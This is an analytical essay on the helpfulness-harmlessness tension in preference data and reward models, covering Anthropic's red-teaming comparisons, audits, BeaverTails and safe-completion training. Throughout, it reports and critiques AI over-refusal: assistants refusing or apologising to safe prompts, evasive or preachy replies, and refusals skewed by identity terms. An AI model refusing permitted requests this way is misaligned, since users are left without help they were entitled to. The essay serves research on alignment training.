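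Bai and colleagues also tested whether any two kinds of comparison would interfere with each other. They combined their data with comparisons of summaries, and their large models did as well on both as models trained on each alone. Training on two kinds of comparison therefore doesn't always cause interference, and the researchers called the clash between helpfulness and harmlessness relatively unique. But every summarisation task opened with the same request to summarise an article, so even a weak model could recognise it. Red-teaming conversations are more varied, and some begin innocently. This test can't show whether helpfulness and harmlessness clash because the values differ or because the prompts are harder to tell apart.

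### Over-cautious assistants

The tension also appeared when Bai and colleagues used their reward models to train assistants. Early in the project, many of the assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help if a user expressed any displeasure.

The researchers found that this happened because refusing is much easier to learn than helping someone well. A short refusal was probably enough to earn a very high score on a red-teaming prompt. As a result, the assistant was trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Plots of the scores during training showed that its harmlessness scores had reached the extreme upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary.

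Collecting more of the same harmlessness data would not have helped, because a refusal is hard to improve on if refusing counts as the least harmful option. The researchers wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they compared to hostage negotiation. Their data contained few examples of this, partly because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply at each turn. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

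Recommending therapy to a mildly annoyed user makes the assistant less helpful and prevents no harm. Most of this over-caution therefore came from misjudging when harmlessness mattered, and a better assistant could have avoided it without becoming less safe.

When crowdworkers judged the finished assistants on helpfulness alone, they still preferred those trained only for helpfulness to those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the ranking depended on the prompts. When professional writers composed both the prompts and competing responses, crowdworkers preferred the responses of the assistant trained for both objectives to the writers' 56% of the time, and those of the helpfulness-only assistant 51% of the time. Bai and colleagues concluded that the tension is real and that caution may slightly reduce performance, but that the tension shrinks as reward models get larger.

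### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova used the same dataset to study what happens inside a reward model when the two objectives are combined. They started with six small language models, three from OpenAI's GPT-2 family of 2019 and three from the newer SmolLM2 family. They trained each one on helpfulness data alone, harmlessness data alone and both together, three times each, for a total of 54 reward models.

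The table gives each model's accuracy on held-out comparisons of the kind it trained on. The last column is the average accuracy of the two specialised models minus that of the mixed model, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Mixed | Cost of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% | 4 |
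| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% | 6 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 6 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% | 4 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% | 1 |

Mixing the objectives reduced performance in every case. Tanwar and Atanasova then tested the models on 25 tasks from three public benchmarks and measured what they call behavioural retention. This is the share of items that the mixed model got right, out of those that at least one of the two specialised models got right. Retention averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks, which they regard as low.

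These numbers overstate the interference, because the specialised models had learned opposite habits. Two sets of prompts from *XSTest* show this, one made up of dangerous requests that a model should refuse and the other of harmless requests that only sound dangerous. The figures are the share of pairs in which the reward models preferred the right answer.

| Training data | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Average |
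|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 12% | 91% | 51% |
| Harmlessness only | 99% | 6% | 52% |
| Mixed | 86% | 64% | 75% |

A model that always preferred refusals would score 100% on the dangerous requests and 0% on the harmless ones, for an average of 50%. The specialised models come close to following a fixed rule like this, one favouring compliance and the other refusal, while the mixed models' preferences depend much more on the request.

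Retention penalises mixed models when one specialised model always complies and the other always refuses. One of the two is then right on every item, so the mixed model would need a perfect score to reach a retention of 1. In practice, retention is then little more than the mixed model's own accuracy. Across the harmlessness tasks, the mixed models' accuracy was 61%, almost the same as their retention of 0.62. On the helpfulness tasks, their accuracy was 50%, compared with a retention of 0.57.

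A similar problem affects one of the study's more surprising results. The harmlessness-only models beat the helpfulness-only models on tests in which the worse answer is polished but doesn't follow the instructions, by 74% to 23% in one case. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes models more robust against superficially helpful answers. But the same harmlessness-only models scored just 18% on an easy test that compares answers from GPT-4 Turbo with those of Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. They seem simply to give polished, compliant answers lower scores, which is correct only when those answers are worse. The helpfulness-only models give them higher scores, as one would expect from two datasets that reward opposite features.

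### Inside the small models

To find out where the objectives interfere, Tanwar and Atanasova picked the 10% of neurons in each reward model that were most active on its training data, then set their activity to zero.

Switching off these neurons in the harmlessness-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Switching them off in the helpfulness-only models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. The researchers concluded that the neurons support one objective and suppress the other.

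A simpler explanation for much of this is that damaging a model tends to make its choices more random, which moves its accuracy towards chance. A model that was below chance therefore appears to improve. In the harmlessness-only models, accuracy on the dangerous *XSTest* requests fell from 99% to 71%, while accuracy on the harmless ones rose from 6% to 33%, so both moved towards the 50% expected by chance. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that switching off the neurons pushed the models' scores closer to zero, as one would expect if the models had become less decisive.

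The evidence on shared neurons is more informative. The most active neurons in the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models overlapped by about 50%, measured as the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either. Picking the same number at random from each layer gave an overlap of 30%. Some of the extra overlap may predate the reward training, since both models started from the same pretrained network. Still, switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to one objective never lowered it by more than 1.2 points.

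The researchers then used activation patching, copying the activity of chosen neurons from a specialised model into the mixed one. They recorded +1 if patches from the helpfulness and harmlessness models changed the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. For shared neurons, the average on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the average for shared neurons was −0.04, which indicates almost no overall pattern.

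So on questions of safety, the two kinds of training push some of the same neurons in opposite directions. Tanwar and Atanasova argue that this competition causes the tension. They may be right about how these reward models work, but the finding gives little evidence about the comparisons themselves, because each specialised model had learned a nearly fixed rule, and the carpet and shed example showed that models can learn opposite rules from two datasets with hardly any conflict pairs.

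### Whether the interference survives in larger models

The largest model in this study has 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth the size of Anthropic's largest in 2022. Tanwar and Atanasova acknowledge this limit. They retrained every parameter to make the internal changes easier to interpret, which made larger models too expensive.

Their own results suggest that model size matters. In the SmolLM2 family, the drop from mixing the data shrank from 6 points to 4 and then to 1 as the models grew. This matches the 2022 experiments, in which larger models lost less from changes in the mixture or the weights. The GPT-2 family doesn't show the same trend, but the largest GPT-2 model's results with mixed data varied much more between runs than any other model's, so its 6-point drop is uncertain.

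Training data and the starting model also affect scores, even among reward models of the same size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a series of reward models trained on 26 million carefully filtered comparisons of many kinds, about 160 times as many as in Anthropic's dataset. The version with 1.7 billion parameters scored 89.1% on the safety section of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, while the mixed SmolLM2 model of the same size scored 46.7%. On a section that tests whether answers stay on topic, the scores were 88.5% and 41.2%.

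Helpfulness and harmlessness also improved together within the Skywork series. On another benchmark, the versions built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models rose from 68.4% to 76.5% on helpfulness and from 69.1% to 75.8% on harmlessness as they grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. This isn't a controlled test of interference, because it doesn't include models trained only on the helpful data or only on the harmless data. A model trained on both can improve on both traits as it grows and still do slightly worse on each than a model trained for that trait alone.

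We therefore can't assume that large reward models suffer the 4-to-6-point losses seen in most of the small ones. But a small average loss can hide larger problems on difficult requests. The largest mixed SmolLM2 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, lost only about one point on ordinary held-out comparisons, but it preferred the wrong answer for 32% of the harmless *XSTest* requests that sound dangerous, compared with 2% of the dangerous ones. Averaged over the two sets, the mixed SmolLM2 models' accuracy rose with size from 68% to 78% to 83%, and almost all of the largest model's remaining errors favored refusing too much.

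## Whether the conflict lies in the values or in how the data was collected

Reward models trained on Anthropic's data tend to favour refusals. This may be because safety requires an assistant to refuse many requests, or because the crowdworkers' task produced a dataset in which a refusal was usually the best available answer. To find out which, researchers have read the comparisons closely, and developers have trained assistants in other ways to see how much of the tension remained.

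### Picking the more harmful reply

In the red-teaming task, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies and then wrote their next message in response to it, so their choice both labelled the replies and decided how the conversation continued. Bai and colleagues note that this moved red-teaming conversations "down" in desirability, while helpfulness conversations moved "up". A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so most comparisons came after the assistant had already given the more harmful of two replies at least once.

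The researchers chose this design because they wanted workers to be able to fully trick the models, which suited their other research on harmful behaviour. In early versions, they had asked workers to pick the least harmful reply. Some workers found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while picking good answers, and they made mistakes.

Suppose a user wants to get back at a colleague by damaging his car. One reply simply refuses, and the other suggests slashing the tyres. The worker picks the more harmful reply, so the refusal enters the dataset as the "chosen" answer, and the conversation moves on to what kind of knife to use. A reward model can learn from this comparison that refusing is better than helping with vandalism, but not that asking what the colleague did, and perhaps talking the user out of it, is better than refusing.

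Bai and colleagues had wanted their assistant to have this skill, that of a "hostage negotiator." To teach it, they would have needed many pairs in which a thoughtful reply beat a bare refusal, and conversations that continued after the thoughtful one. Their procedure cut those conversations off, and they advised other developers to have workers mostly pick the reply that moves the conversation in a better direction.

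Even when both replies were harmless, the worker had to call one more harmful. An explanation of why a request is wrong still discusses the subject, so a worker might object to something in it, but "I can't answer that" contains nothing to object to. *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published later in 2022, acknowledges that the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. It adds that after one objectionable question, the resulting assistant could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

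### An audit of the less harmful answers

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2024) checked what the dataset contained as a result of the workers' choices. They read the 4,200 answers marked as less harmful in a random tenth of the red-teaming comparisons and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Share | What the chosen answer does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons or explains what is wrong | Calls a remark about old people being a burden unfair and offers to talk about it |
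| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Fails to perform, for instance by writing nonsense or misunderstanding the question | Prints a placeholder when asked for a list of perverse words |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Helps with the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion, but less badly than the alternative | Recommends buying a slave online when asked about paying a worker off the books |

The audit didn't rate how helpful the answers were, so we can't tell from it how many of the pairs are conflict pairs. But the groups differ in what they could reveal about values.

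In a textbook conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, one answer declines a dangerous request and the other fulfils it. Pairs with an acceptable answer come closest to this, but they show a conflict only if the rejected answer helps the user in some way, which a string of insults about old people would not.

In the unhelpful group, the assistant was harmless only because it failed. If the rejected answer did what the user asked, the pair still counts as a conflict under the BeaverTails rule, because helpfulness there doesn't depend on harm. But a competent assistant would give neither answer. Suppose a nonsensical reply scores 0 out of 10 for helpfulness and 10 for safety, while a harmful one scores 8 and 1. Choosing the safe reply gives up 8 points of helpfulness. If a third reply declines but offers a useful alternative, scoring 5 and 10, choosing safety gives up only 3 points. The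 two original answers do conflict, but they make the conflict between the values look much larger than it is.

A model learns even less about when to refuse from the harmful group, since the label only ranks one harmful answer above another. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice". The chosen answer may be safer because it gives fewer usable details, in which case the pair would count as a conflict under the BeaverTails rule. Or it may only be less rude, and then helpfulness and harmlessness needn't conflict.

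Some of the prompts couldn't have produced a value conflict. For example, crowdworkers asked whether time flows only forward, what noises dinosaurs made and what the assistant would write in alphabet soup.

Sorting the answers into groups takes judgment, and the researchers labelled most answers only once. When they relabelled 400 of them, agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The groups stayed about the same size, so the overall shares are more reliable than the individual labels. The researchers also sorted the harmlessness items in a small test set by Anthropic's researchers, and found 62% acceptable, 26% unhelpful and 12% harmful.

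### Learning to apologise

A dataset with so few good refusals can still teach models to refuse, because a reward model learns from which answer was chosen in each comparison. Even a rare kind of answer can get a high score if it is nearly always chosen over the alternative. This would explain why the models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained only on the red-teaming half preferred refusals for almost every kind of request.

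Chehbouni and colleagues found that models also learned from the failures. They used DPO to train three older language models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. Models trained only on the helpfulness data refused about 0.1% of the safe prompts in *XSTest*. Those trained on the full dataset refused between 16% and 34% of the safe prompts and between 44% and 63% of the dangerous ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of one model's answers, compared with 0.1% when the same model was trained only on the helpfulness data.

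Many of these apologies had nothing to do with safety. When the researchers asked one model how to terminate a contract, it apologised and said it didn't understand the question. They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the refusals they counted were probably misunderstandings like this one. Such apologies come from copying a weaker model's limitations, not from a conflict between values.

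The models also picked up associations between groups of people and danger. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming half, while "young" and "old" are more common in the helpful half. After training on the full dataset, one model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 30% of those that mentioned young people.

To test the effect of these words, the researchers removed every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, about 4% of the dataset. The same model's refusals of safe *XSTest* prompts then fell from 34% to 23%, but its refusals of dangerous prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%. Filtering therefore seems to have made that model less likely to refuse in general, as well as weakening some false associations. Another model refused slightly more safe prompts after the filtering.

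Later researchers gave these flaws little attention. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the 2022 work and found that half presented the trade-off as a consequence of making models safe. Few readers would learn from these papers that poor data or oversimplified goals might be responsible. The survey relied on Google Scholar's relevance ranking, which favours widely cited papers, so it reflects the standard account better than the whole field. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, for example when someone wants instructions for a murder, but they object to using such cases to excuse a model that refuses an innocent question because it names an ethnic group.

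### A refusal marked as the worse answer

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran into similar problems in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* when they looked for pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. They started with 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset related to BeaverTails, and 49,388 from Anthropic's data, using only conversations with a single exchange. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer was safe, and only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs (11.8%) passed. The audit's share of acceptable answers is the same only by coincidence, since it measures something else.

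The other combinations follow from the published percentages. In the Anthropic data, for example, the rejected answer was unsafe in 12.8% of pairs. The rejected answer was unsafe and the chosen one safe in 8.0% of pairs, so both must have been unsafe in 4.8%.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic, single exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
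| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Most labeled pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF contain two unsafe answers, while most in the Anthropic sample contain two safe ones. A pair can fail the test without being a conflict pair. If both answers to a cooking question are safe, for example, the label may only record which recipe is better.

Kumar and colleagues found that 6.6% of the chosen answers in their Anthropic sample were unsafe, while Chehbouni and colleagues called 43.7% harmful in their audit. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of conversations. The audit covered only red-teaming comparisons, which make up about 27% of the whole dataset. If Kumar and colleagues' single-exchange sample has a similar mix and nearly all its answers to ordinary questions are safe, we would expect about 12% of its chosen answers to be harmful (0.27 × 43.7%). Restricting the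 sample to single exchanges should lower that further, because red-teaming conversations were designed to get worse with each turn.

The judges also used different criteria. GPT-4o-mini applied a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment, whereas the auditors checked whether the assistant had gone along with the red-teamer. In a separate test on 200 answers, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time, and 13 of the 14 mismatches were unsafe answers it had labelled safe. It may therefore have missed some harm in the training data too. It would also have labelled many of the audit's nonsensical answers safe, so even the cleaned dataset may teach models to give polite but unhelpful answers.

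Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a request for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?", and the rejected one politely declines to give the address. They explain that "rejected" in Anthropic's data means less helpful, not less safe. That is true of the helpfulness half, but Chehbouni and colleagues list the same request among the red-teaming prompts. If this pair came from the red-teaming task, the worker was supposed to pick the more harmful reply and probably picked the refusal by mistake.

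Under either explanation, the pair is poor evidence of a value conflict. Neither answer reveals the address, so neither puts the senator at risk. The chosen answer is no more useful than the other, since the user has already asked the question. A model trained on the pair may still learn that sounding willing is better than declining. A better reply would have kept her home address private and given her office address, so that a constituent could write to her.

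### Rewarding better refusals

If much of the tension came from how developers collected the data, changing what they reward should reduce it. Anthropic tried this in *Constitutional AI*. The researchers gave red-teaming prompts to an assistant trained only for helpfulness, then had it criticise its answers using written principles and revise them. In one example, it first recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, then rewrote the answer to explain that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers trained a new model on these revisions. They then had an AI model use the principles to label which of two answers from the new model was less harmful, and combined these labels with human labels for helpfulness.

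The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers found it less harmful than earlier assistants that were equally helpful. This shows that an assistant can decline harmful requests without shutting down the conversation. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from dropping the old instruction, because the researchers also changed who supplied the harmlessness labels and how training began.

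In a later study, the researchers told crowdworkers that when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that gave an explanation. The difference in harmlessness between the helpfulness-only assistant and the one trained on both kinds of human data was much smaller than in the earlier study. The researchers attributed this to the new instruction, although they had also hired different workers. Some of the original difference apparently reflected a preference for evasive answers.

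Even with better feedback, too much training made the assistant preachy or led it to add stock reassurances, such as telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help. A small trade-off also remained when the AI judge reasoned step by step before choosing, as the assistant trained on its labels became slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

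OpenAI later ran a more controlled test. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse. The other received a reward of

r = h × s

where h is the answer's helpfulness and s its safety, each between 0 and 1. Helpfulness could mean doing what the user asked or offering a clear explanation and good alternatives. Detailed instructions for a crime might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 would earn 0.1, while a refusal that pointed to something useful might earn 0.6. The model therefore had a reason to improve on a refusal, which Anthropic's red-teaming comparisons had rarely provided.

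Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They judged the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, with ties making up the rest. The reviewers hadn't seen OpenAI's safety policy, so the result didn't depend on the company's definition of safety. Automated grading showed a small drop in safety on malicious requests about illegal acts, though the researchers thought these failures were probably less severe.

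Kumar and colleagues' cleaned pairs also produced little over-refusal. The researchers used them to train three models whose safety training others had removed. With ordinary DPO, the average rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks fell from about 85% to 23.5%, and none of the models refused more than 1.6% of the harmless *XSTest* prompts on average. These models were much stronger than those in the audit, and the researchers didn't train a comparison group on the uncleaned pairs. The result shows that safety data need not cause much over-refusal, but it doesn't show that cleaning the data kept over-refusal low.

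### Requests with no fully useful and safe answer

Some of the tension remains after all of these changes. Yuan and colleagues give the example of someone who wants exact specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic material from 25 metres away, including the current, battery and wiring. The person may be setting up a fireworks display or building a bomb. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, which had learned when to refuse, gave full instructions when the request sounded technical and refused when it sounded more suspicious, though both versions asked for the same information.

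GPT-5, trained with the new method, withheld the numbers but told the user which safety standards to consult and offered to draft questions for the equipment's supplier. This is far more useful than a refusal, but a licensed technician still doesn't get the calculation. As with the question about a fatal dose, better annotation can't help the honest user without also helping a dangerous one who uses the same words.

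Giving only general information doesn't always solve the problem. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a study of requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, distinguishes refusals, direct answers, high-level answers, and answers that turn the request into a safer task. Direct answers were often unsafe, but the study also warns developers against treating abstraction as a substitute for safety. A general answer can still contain the one idea that a malicious user was missing, and making it vaguer also makes it less useful to everyone else.

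*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* found almost no trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness overall, but mild ones appeared when the researchers varied the strength of each kind of training in smaller steps.

### How much each explanation covers

Yuan and colleagues used an automated judge to score the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious requests, from 1 for a bare refusal to 4 for fully doing what the user asked. Switching from refusal training to the new method raised the average by more than one point. The refusal-trained model averaged at least 1, so it was at most three points short of full helpfulness. Better training therefore recovered more than a third of the missing helpfulness, while safety stayed about the same. This estimate is approximate because the steps on the scale may not be equal.

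How much of the remainder is a value conflict again depends on the definition of helpfulness. Under Askell and colleagues' definition, a good refusal of a clearly malicious request may lose no helpfulness. Under the BeaverTails rule, the refusal does lose helpfulness, and no improvement in data collection can change that.

For ordinary requests, data collection and training explain most of the tension, since refusing or misunderstanding a harmless question protects nobody. The values conflict mainly in requests like the one about pyrotechnics, where honest and dangerous users need the same details. Better comparisons can teach an assistant to offer more help within a safe limit, but the developer still has to decide where that limit is.

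## How many comparisons set one good trait against another

If an annotator tossed a coin to pick the more helpful of two answers and tossed it again to pick the more harmless one, the two labels would disagree half the time. A dataset whose labels disagree in 50% of pairs may therefore contain no value conflicts. Any count of conflict pairs should be compared with the number that unrelated labels would produce, and some published counts look much less striking after that comparison.

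### Two human labels on the same answers

The most direct count comes from BeaverTails, which labels each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Li and colleagues found that the two labels favoured different answers in 53.83% of pairs in a subset called BeaverTails-10K. Unrelated labels would disagree in 50% of pairs. With about 10,000 pairs, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the excess is small but probably not due to chance.

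The prompts were far from typical because Ji and colleagues took them from the opening questions of red-teaming conversations. They had Alpaca-7B, a weak model, write several answers to each prompt with increased randomness. Annotators marked 55% of the answers in the full dataset unsafe.

Annotators also had to ignore harm when they judged helpfulness, and when they judged harmlessness they had to rank any answer that was safe in all 14 harm categories above any answer that wasn't. *Safe RLHF*, which follows the same procedure, gives an example in which a user asks how to become a serial killer. A well-organised plan wins on helpfulness, and a refusal wins on harmlessness. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to models that handle images, tells annotators to score a bare refusal 0 for helpfulness and a detailed answer fairly high, even if it raises ethical concerns. Under instructions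 like these, a refusal paired with detailed help for a crime is a conflict pair by definition.

Even so, the count is close to 50%, partly because many pairs don't set a safe answer against an unsafe one. If 55% of answers are unsafe, no more than about half of the pairs can be mixed in this way (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.49). In the other pairs, annotators had to choose the less harmful of two safe answers or of two unsafe ones. Ji and colleagues also trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and found no significant correlation between its scores and whether an answer was safe.

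*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a later dataset from the same group, is larger in scope but has no published count of conflicts between the two traits. It contains 166,800 comparisons of answers from three versions of Alpaca. Language models wrote most of the prompts, which cover 19 kinds of harm at three levels of severity, and people and an AI system labelled the answers jointly. The dataset includes both single overall judgments and dual labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so anyone with it could check how often the traits conflict and which one the overall judgments favour.

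Kumar and colleagues checked the safety of answers in a sample of this dataset. Only 16.3% of pairs contained one safe and one unsafe answer, so at most that share could have set a safe refusal against harmful help. Most of the other pairs contained two unsafe answers, and those pairs could also involve conflicts.

For ordinary requests, the nearest equivalent is HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers on five traits, including correctness and verbosity. Li and colleagues converted the scores into one label per trait, marking one of the two answers as better, and counted a pair as a conflict if any two labels differed. If *k* labels are unrelated, the chance that they all match is 2 × (1/2)^*k*, so the expected share of conflicts rises quickly as traits are added.

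| Dataset | Traits compared | Pairs with a conflict | Expected if the traits were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2 | 53.83% | 50% |
| HelpSteer | 3 | 11.86% | 75% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 15.89% | 87.5% |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 17.94% | 93.75% |

The five HelpSteer traits agree far more often than unrelated traits would, so the conflict is mild compared with chance, although Li and colleagues describe the figures as evidence of how severe the problem is. No two of the traits can clash in more than 17.94% of comparisons, because that total already includes every such clash. But harmlessness isn't one of the five, and it's debatable whether verbosity is a good trait. The count also depends on how the conversion treated tied scores.

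### What mistakes do to the count

Annotators make many mistakes, and a mistake in one label can look exactly like a value conflict. Suppose the traits truly conflict in a share *c* of pairs, and the helpfulness and harmlessness labels are wrong with probabilities *e*₁ and *e*₂. The two labels disagree if an odd number of three things happen to a pair: the traits conflict, the helpfulness label is wrong, or the harmlessness label is wrong. If the traits agree, one mistake makes them appear to conflict, but a second mistake makes the labels agree again.

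To find the probability of an odd number, give each event the value −1 if it happens and +1 if it doesn't. The product of the three values is −1 exactly when the labels disagree. An event with probability *p* has an average value of 1 − 2*p*, and if the events are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. It follows that

disagreement = ½[1 − (1 − 2c)(1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)]

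We can estimate the error rates from how often two annotators agree. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which gives an agreement rate of

A = ½[1 + (1 − 2e)²]

BeaverTails annotators agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness judgments and 60.91% of harmlessness judgments. These rates imply errors in about 25% of helpfulness labels and 27% of harmlessness labels. With these error rates, the first formula gives 38% of pairs that would look like conflicts even if there were none (*c* = 0).

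At the other extreme, if every pair were a true conflict, the labels would disagree in only 62% of pairs. Mistakes therefore narrow the possible range from 0–100% to 38–62%, which moves every count towards 50%. Because the observed 53.83% is above 50%, correcting for mistakes raises it, to a true conflict share of about 66%.

That estimate assumes that all pairs are equally hard to judge, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that annotators all give the same labels on clear pairs and guess on the rest, which are neutral. An average agreement rate of about 62% then means that only 23% of pairs are clear. Guesses on the other 77% produce apparent conflicts in about 38% of all pairs. The remaining 15 points must come from clear conflicts, which leaves about 8% of pairs as clear agreements.

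So the same labels are compatible with a conflict share of 66% or 15%, depending on where the mistakes fall. The share could be even lower, around 8%, but only if hardly any pair clearly favoured the same answer on both traits. The account that gives 15% seems closer to what the annotators faced. They agreed 82% of the time on whether a single answer was safe but only 61% on which of two was less harmful, as we would expect if the two answers in many pairs were about equally safe.

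### One annotator for both labels

Both calculations also assume that mistakes in the two labels are independent, but in BeaverTails the same annotator ranked the answers on both traits. Someone who misreads the question or dislikes an answer may get both labels wrong. When both traits truly favor the same answer, two wrong labels still agree, so shared mistakes produce less disagreement than independent ones. With error rates of 25% and 27% and no true conflicts, disagreement could fall from 38% to less than 2% if mistakes coincided as often as possible.

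Annotators can also see conflicts that aren't there, for example by assuming that a detailed answer to a nasty question is always both more helpful and more harmful. If the two mistakes never occurred together, the labels would disagree in 52% of pairs even without any true conflicts, which is almost the observed figure. Nobody has published the correlation between the mistakes, so we can't tell which effect is stronger. *Safe RLHF* reports that some crowdworkers found it hard to understand traits that had been "artificially decoupled", which could lead to either kind of mistake.

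If the people who scored HelpSteer had made independent mistakes as often as those who labeled BeaverTails, even two traits that always agreed would have appeared to conflict in 38% of pairs. Only 12% of HelpSteer pairs show a conflict, even with three traits. So either HelpSteer's labels are more reliable, or its scorers tended to give answers they liked high marks for everything.

AI judges can create false agreement in a similar way. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) measured how strongly two traits were related before training, then tested whether one model could improve on both. The measurements predicted the outcome on HelpSteer but not on UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 scored. One plausible reason, according to the study, is that GPT-4's scores follow an answer's length more closely than people's scores do. If the honesty and helpfulness scores both rise with length, they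 will both favor the longer answer, even when one answer is more honest and the other more helpful.

### Counting with reward models

Most preference datasets have no dual labels, so researchers often use a reward model for each trait instead. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, define a pair as reward-consistent if the chosen answer beats the rejected one on every trait:

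r_j(chosen) > r_j(rejected) for every trait j

They report that 60% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, fail this test for helpfulness and harmlessness. Fewer than half of the pairs may be value conflicts, though, because a pair also fails if both reward models prefer the rejected answer. In that case the two traits agree, and either the label or both scores are wrong.

Chance also produces many failures. Good reward models match the labels in general preference data roughly 75% of the time. If the helpfulness scorer matches them that often, and the harmlessness scores are unrelated to both the labels and the helpfulness scores, the chosen answer wins on both traits in 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of pairs. The other 62.5% fail, slightly more than Xu and colleagues found. A 60% failure rate would suggest systematic conflict only if the helpfulness scorer matched the labels more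 than 80% of the time.

The scorers themselves may still disagree often. If the helpfulness scorer ranks the chosen answer higher in 75% of pairs and both scorers do so in 40%, then they disagree in the 35% where only the helpfulness scorer ranks it higher. They may also disagree in some of the 25% of pairs where the helpfulness scorer ranks the rejected answer higher. In total, they disagree in 35% to 60% of pairs, a range that includes the 50% expected by chance.

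One of Xu and colleagues' examples suggests that some of this disagreement has little to do with harm. A software developer asks how to get the most out of OpenAI's models, and the original chosen and rejected answers both give tips. The researchers' method replaces the chosen answer with one that also advises the developer to respect ethical guidelines. They describe this addition as text for harmlessness. Neither original answer would have hurt anyone, so a person would probably call the pair neutral. A harmlessness scorer that gives such reminders higher scores will still rank the two answers, and when the rejected one scores higher, the pair counts as inconsistent.

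The 75% figure comes from another dataset. *Helpful or Safe?* tests a version of UltraFeedback that developers have used to train open chatbots such as Zephyr-7B. UltraFeedback has separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but this version reduces them to one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. The researchers rescored 500 random pairs with three reward models.

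| Scorer | Matched the label | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, general quality | 73.0% | 50% |
| ArmoRM-8B, general quality | 74.6% | 50% |
| ArmoRM-8B's separate safety score | 45.2% | 50% |

The safety score matched the labels less often than chance, with a p-value of 0.033. The study presents this as a sign that the labels favour helpfulness over safety. The effect is small, and with 500 pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to almost 50%.

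We can convert the result into a rough share of pairs. Let *c* be the share of conflict pairs and *a* the share of agreement pairs, and suppose the labels record helpfulness correctly. If the safety scorer is always right about these pairs and chooses at random on neutral ones, it will contradict the label in (1 + c − a)/2 of all pairs. Setting this equal to 54.8% gives c − a = 9.6%, so conflicts would outnumber agreements by about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1 to 18 points.

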